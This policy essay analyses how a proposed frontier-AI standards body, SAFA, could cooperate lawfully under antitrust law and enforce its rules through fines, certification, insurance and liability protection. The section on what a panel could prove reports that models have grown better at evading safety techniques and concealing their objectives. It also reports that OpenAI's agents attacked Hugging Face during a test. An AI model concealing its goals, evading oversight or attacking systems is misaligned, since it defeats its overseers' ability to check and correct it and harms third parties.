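**A common test** is also fairly safe. Developers would agree on how to measure whether a model helps people build weapons, but each would decide what to do about the result. The main danger is that the test favours the companies that wrote it. In 1980 makers of steel electrical pipe packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted against allowing plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that one of these makers was not immune from antitrust law just because governments often adopted the association's standards. SAFA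 would face the same accusation if its founders wrote a test that open-weight models could never pass.

**A common release condition** is much riskier. Developers who all promise never to release a model that fails have agreed to limit what they sell, whereas if SAFA only refuses to certify the model, its developer can still release it and let customers decide. The developers' best defense is that customers cannot check a model's safety themselves and will buy more confidently if every model meets a minimum standard. That would be a benefit to competition, which the engineers who tried to ban competitive bidding could not show.

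This defense is weaker for the worst dangers, because the victims of an engineered disease, for example, would mostly not be the developer's customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason, but it could also be less lenient, since courts usually look for benefits to customers in the market where competition is reduced.

**A joint slowdown** is the riskiest form of cooperation under antitrust law. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. It judged the football plan under the more lenient rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist without some agreed limits, but it still struck the plan down. AI developers can produce their models without agreeing on a pace, so that reason for leniency would not apply to them.

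Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer would pause work on any model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The others would pause work on similar models until somebody had fixed the problem. If each developer decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be low, but they would be unlikely to all stop. A formal agreement would be more effective but much easier to challenge in court, because the promises, inspections and penalties that made it credible would also be the plaintiffs' best evidence that it existed.

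Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement among the developers. But one developer's failed test would still stop its competitors' work, so a court could treat the contracts as one agreement.

### Applying the RTP letter to releases and slowdowns

The RTP letter gives some support for a SAFA release condition. The Clearing House's owners held most of the country's deposits, but the department did not object to a plan that let outsiders join and kept the owners from setting the most sensitive fee. SAFA could copy the economists' panel by having outside experts decide what score a model needs to pass. Developers could send the passing score back with reasons but could not change it.

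However, no bank had to promise to withhold its own products until they met RTP's standards, and banks could keep using other payment systems. The closest equivalent would be for SAFA to refuse certificates to models that fail but leave developers free to release them. A binding promise not to release failing models would go beyond anything the department considered in 2017, even with an independent panel.

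The letter offers almost no support for a joint slowdown. RTP was expected to give customers a faster service, while a slowdown would make them wait longer for better models. The department also asked whether fewer banks could have provided the service. A slowdown works only if nearly all the leading developers join, because any that stayed out could take the lead. But such broad membership would also make the slowdown more harmful to competition.

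Developers who want to slow down together should seek a statute or a Defense Production Act agreement. SAFA could meanwhile ask for a business review letter about its tests. If it asked in December 2026 and the review took as long as RTP's, the answer would come in November 2027, when many of the original tests would be out of date. The request should therefore describe how SAFA will write and replace its tests, so that SAFA does not have to ask again each time a test changes.

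## What an AI body could do to a member that breaks its rules

Even if the law permits its rules, SAFA might be unable to make its members follow them. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the plans for an AI body. The plans' sponsors mostly agree that a model should meet a standard before release, but they have not explained who would check, or what would happen if a developer disputed or ignored a finding. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up a new organization. Without penalties, SAFA could become another organization of that kind.

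Payment networks can punish their members for four reasons:

1. A bank cannot easily do without the network, so losing its membership would hurt.
2. Many breaches can be counted, so a panel can prove them.
3. One bank's carelessness costs other banks money, which gives them a reason to report it and to support penalties.
4. Outsiders cannot offer the same service, so members that obey the rules do not lose customers to companies that ignore them.

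These four reasons were true enough to make penalties believable, though none was ever completely true. Banks could move from BankAmericard to Interbank, and American Express competed with both from outside. All four reasons are weaker for AI developers.

### Developers can manage without a standards body

A bank that Swift disconnects can hardly send money abroad, but a developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models and would lose only a certificate that customers have so far managed without.

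Developers do depend on each other in other ways. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with it. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs through May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the terms from SpaceX's prospectus. The payments come to $3.75 billion a quarter, or about 22 percent of the $17 billion in revenue that Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported for the third quarter of 2026. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

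SpaceX could therefore hurt Anthropic far more than SAFA could. But SAFA has no say in the contract, and SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by cancelling it. Customers would also suspect another motive if a company cut off a competitor in the name of safety. If SAFA's members agreed on the cutoff, it could be an illegal boycott.

Companies outside the body are a bigger problem for AI than American Express was for the banks, because some of them give their models away. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while people are using it. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. However, they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled, and none is adequate against a capable government running a model itself. A cloud company's controls can still work on an open-weight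 model that somebody has retrained to remove its safeguards, but not if the model runs on a private computer.

Thomas's partial answer is a law that would forbid cloud companies and resellers to offer models that had not met American standards. Businesses account for most AI use and much of the risk, and they usually get foreign models through those companies, so the law would keep most business customers from leaving SAFA's members for less careful foreign competitors. But SAFA cannot pass a law, and this one would do less about terrorists, who need only one copy of a dangerous model.

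### What a panel could prove

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic has told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, "may decline as a result". Nolan also reports that the models do a growing share of Anthropic's coding and safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect it. If Anthropic cannot tell whether a model is misaligned, an outside panel will struggle to prove that Anthropic should have known.

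A panel could avoid that question by judging what the developer did. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. A panel can often use records for the first task. ARI would have developers report, for example, how much of their computing power goes to research that AI systems do on their own, and what share of the results a person reviews. If a developer had promised that people would review 5 percent of these results and its logs showed that they had reviewed only 2 percent, a panel could find a breach without knowing whether the unreviewed work was dangerous.

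A developer could still meet every such target and release a dangerous model. It also controls the records. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to company emails, executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. A receiving bank can count bad debits itself, but no competitor could have seen from outside that OpenAI's checks were inadequate. SAFA would have depended on an employee to report it, so members should promise not to punish employees who report such breaches.

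### Who pays for an accident

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everybody else. That is normal for a document meant for investors, but the people it leaves out are most likely to suffer from an accident. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly said that the costs of developers' unsafe decisions "are borne by the American people".

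Developers would also bear some of the harm from an incident. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that an incident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its own business. This gives every developer a reason to want the others to be careful.

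This reason is weaker than the one the banks had. An acquirer that lost money when an issuer collapsed knew how much it had lost and who owed it the money. A developer has no comparable claim against OpenAI for damage to the industry's reputation. It may even gain from a competitor's trouble. In June the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026), which gave developers it had not been using a chance to win its business.

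SAFA could give its members a more direct stake in each other's safety by contract, as MasterCard did when it let its board charge the surviving members when another member failed. Suppose five developers each put $500 million into a fund for victims, and one of them causes $1.3 billion of damage. The fund would first use up that developer's $500 million, then take $200 million from each of the other four. Each member would then want to know how the others were testing their models. Developers might refuse to insure their competitors, though, and the fund would cover only a small part of a catastrophe.

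### How large a fine would have to be

Nacha can fine a bank up to $500,000 a month for its most serious class of violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $185 million a day, or about $500,000 every four minutes.

A fine deters a breach only if it is larger than the gain divided by the chance of detection. Suppose Anthropic released a model 30 days before SAFA finished testing it, the model raised revenue by 10 percent in that time, and Anthropic kept half of the increase after paying to run the model. The gain would be $185 million a day × 10 percent × 30 days × one half, or about $278 million.

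| Chance of detection | Fine that cancels the expected gain | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $308 million | 1.7 days |
| 50% | $555 million | 3 days |
| 25% | $1.1 billion | 6 days |
| 10% | $2.8 billion | 15 days |

These assumptions may be too low, since a developer that releases first might win customers who stay for years. The chance of detection also depends on the breach. Anyone can see an early public release, so a fine near the top of the table might be enough. Skipping part of a test, or using an untested model inside the company, is much easier to hide.

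A $555 million fine would nearly have doubled Anthropic's $567 million operating loss for the quarter. Anthropic would pay it only if leaving SAFA would be worse for it or a court enforced the contract. SAFA could make collection easier by taking a deposit from each member, but the member could still sue to get it back, arguing, as Genesco did against Visa, that the charge was an unlawful penalty. Visa could at least base its charges on the banks' losses, whereas SAFA would have no loss to cite if an early release harmed nobody.

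SAFA could also penalize a developer by delaying certification instead of imposing a fine. If a developer released a model 30 days early, and SAFA had a 50 percent chance of detecting it, SAFA could refuse to certify the developer's next model for 60 days. The cost would grow with the developer's revenue, and SAFA would not have to estimate in dollars what the developer gained by releasing early. The developer could still release the next model without a certificate. This would reduce the antitrust risk, but it also means the penalty would work only if customers wanted the certificate.

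### What could replace the threat of expulsion

| Penalty | Who must agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of certification | SAFA's members, and customers who value the certificate | No certificate exists |
| Loss of government business | The White House or individual agencies | No known rule ties purchases to SAFA |
| Loss of cloud or customer contracts | Each cloud company or customer | Contracts exist, but none is known to mention SAFA |
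| Costlier insurance | Insurers | Insurance exists, but not enough for a catastrophe |
| Published findings | Members, when they join | Some outside evaluators already publish |
| Loss of protection from lawsuits | Congress or a state legislature | A proposal; Congress has not enacted it |

**Certification.** *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a certificate may matter more to developers than an ordinary fine. Developers hope to automate office work for large companies, and customers such as banks and hospitals need to show their own regulators that they chose a safe supplier. This would give SAFA some power over developers that depend on such customers, but little over those that mainly sell subscriptions to individuals.

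SAFA would need smaller penalties as well. Thomas suggests extra tests for a borderline model and closer monitoring of repeat offenders. His plan reserves large fines and suspensions for a supervising agency, but SAFA has no such agency above it. He would also license the safety officers who approve each developer's tests. SAFA could do this by contract, and take away the licence of an officer who signed a false statement. Losing the licence would hurt the officer however rich the employer was. But managers could blame the officer for their own decisions, so the officer would need the right to refuse to sign and to take the dispute to SAFA.

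**Government purchasing.** The US government has already tried this penalty, the loss of federal business, on Anthropic in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court called the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

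Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was still about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Some agencies may have kept buying, and revenue might have grown faster without the loss of government business, but the loss clearly did not cripple the company. The indirect effects could be more serious, since Anthropic warned that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Any rule tying government purchases to SAFA's standards should list the breaches that count, so that officials could not use it to punish a developer over an unrelated disagreement.

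**Cloud and customer contracts.** Anthropic gets much of its revenue through a few customers and distributors, including Microsoft and SpaceX. If even one of their contracts let the customer leave when Anthropic lost its certificate, that loss could cost Anthropic more than a SAFA fine. Each customer would have to negotiate its own clause, because a joint demand would raise antitrust questions. Customers that also own AI developers might hesitate to ask for one, since Anthropic could ask for the same clause when it bought from them.

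**Insurance.** An insurer could charge certified developers less and raise the price if SAFA revoked a certificate. It would have its own money at stake and usually wouldn't be selling a competing model. Insurers could also influence directors personally, through the policies that cover directors against lawsuits. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that these policies were becoming more expensive for Anthropic, and that insurance had not covered the full cost of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

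Insurance would do least about the worst accidents. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $500 million or $20 billion, so it has no financial reason to charge more for the larger risk.

**Published findings.** SAFA could publish its findings without help from a government or an insurer, as long as members agreed to this when they joined. The other penalties depend on publication, because customers and insurers cannot react to a breach they have not heard about. Findings should be specific enough to act on. "Released the model 12 days before the cyber tests ended" would be more useful to a hospital than a grade of B.

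### Ball's offer of protection from lawsuits

Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, proposed rewarding developers for accepting oversight. A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifiers. Developers could choose to join a certifier, which would set safety standards and audit its members every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. This protection would never cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the certifier could withdraw it from a developer that broke its standards.

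The chip-card rule moved losses onto whichever side had not adopted the chip. Ball's plan would similarly leave uncertified developers with losses that certified ones avoid. Ball argues that developers should not normally pay for misuse anyway, just as a phone company does not pay when criminals use its lines for fraud. Without a law, juries with no expertise would set the first standards for AI by deciding unusual cases one at a time.

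How much the threat of losing protection would deter a developer depends on which lawsuits it expects. If it expected five fraud cases a year, each with a 20 percent chance of a $40 million judgment, protection would save it an average of $40 million a year, plus lawyers' fees. That is far less than the $278 million from the early release. If it also faced a 1 percent chance each year of a $50 billion judgment after a disaster, protection would be worth $540 million a year. The threat of losing it for a year would then deter the early release if the chance of detection was above about 51 percent.

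Most of that value comes from protecting the developer in the disaster, where protection is hardest to defend. Ball would let legislators end or weaken the protection for incidents above a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. That would be fairer to victims, but in this example it would bring the value of joining back to $40 million.

The protection would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident either. OpenAI's own agents caused the harm during a test, without any misuse by a customer, and Ball leaves developers liable for what their models do in internal use. A class action over the incident also relies partly on a California computer-fraud statute, but Ball's protection covers only torts, which are wrongs defined mostly by judge-made law. Withdrawing the protection could therefore punish a developer for misaligned models only indirectly, by exposing it to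 lawsuits over its customers' conduct.

ARI rejects this kind of exchange. Under its plan, passing an inspection would give a developer neither immunity nor a presumption that it had been careful. Government examiners would inspect developers at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of independent inspectors. Only the government could impose binding penalties. In an emergency, named senior officials could stop a developer's work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

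ARI can leave out the reward that Ball needs to draw developers into his voluntary system, because ARI's rules would be compulsory. If Congress will pass such rules, ARI's plan is better, since victims keep their right to sue. But Congress looked unlikely to pass them in September, when House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI "elusive". Ball designed his plan so that a state could adopt it alone. One possible compromise, which Ball mentions as a weaker option, is to presume that a certified developer was careful but let victims prove otherwise.

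The most useful part of Ball's plan for SAFA may be that it gives developers a stake in each other's conduct. If the government found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer that relied on it would lose protection. A careful developer would have reason to avoid a lenient certifier, or to complain about it. Ball wants several certifiers so that they compete on cost and try different methods. Having several would also make it easier for the government to shut one down. If SAFA certified nearly every frontier developer, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and officials might overlook a lot of negligence before doing that.

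### When the body has only a few members

SAFA might have only five members, compared with Visa's thousands. This would make bargaining easier, because only ten pairs of companies would have to negotiate and their chief executives already know each other. Thomas also expects members to support enforcement against their competitors. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some member will usually gain from applying it.

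But a small group can break up quickly. Suppose five developers each have $40 billion in annual sales and spend $400 million a year on common tests. One leaves, saves the $400 million and starts releasing its models earlier. If this wins it 3 percent of the other four's sales, it gains another $4.8 billion, and each of them loses $1.2 billion. That is three times what each spends on the tests, so they have a strong reason to leave too. Visa had many more members, so one bank leaving would hardly have affected the others.

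A large member could also threaten to leave if SAFA penalized it. SAFA would then have to choose between punishing the member and keeping it, as Bank of America had to when a powerful licensee broke the rules. The other members would be poor judges because they would all compete with the accused developer. They might gain from delaying its next model, but they might also go easy on it because they could be accused later. Nacha can replace a panel member who has a conflict of interest, but every developer in SAFA would have one, so only SAFA's independent directors should decide cases.

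SAFA's members could also agree to give 12 months' notice before leaving, during which they would still have to submit to tests, audits and penalties. Developers replace their best models within months, so a member could not escape a test of its next model by resigning the week before. SAFA could hold a departing member's deposit until it had finished any open investigation, and it could publish the result.

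The founders will probably want a clause that frees the others from the rules if one of them leaves. This would reassure a developer that feared being the only one to test properly, but it would also let any founder end the arrangement by leaving. SAFA could limit this risk by having the clause suspend only the rules that delay releases. The duties to report incidents, protect models from theft and admit auditors would stay in force, since a developer that meets them loses little to a competitor that does not.
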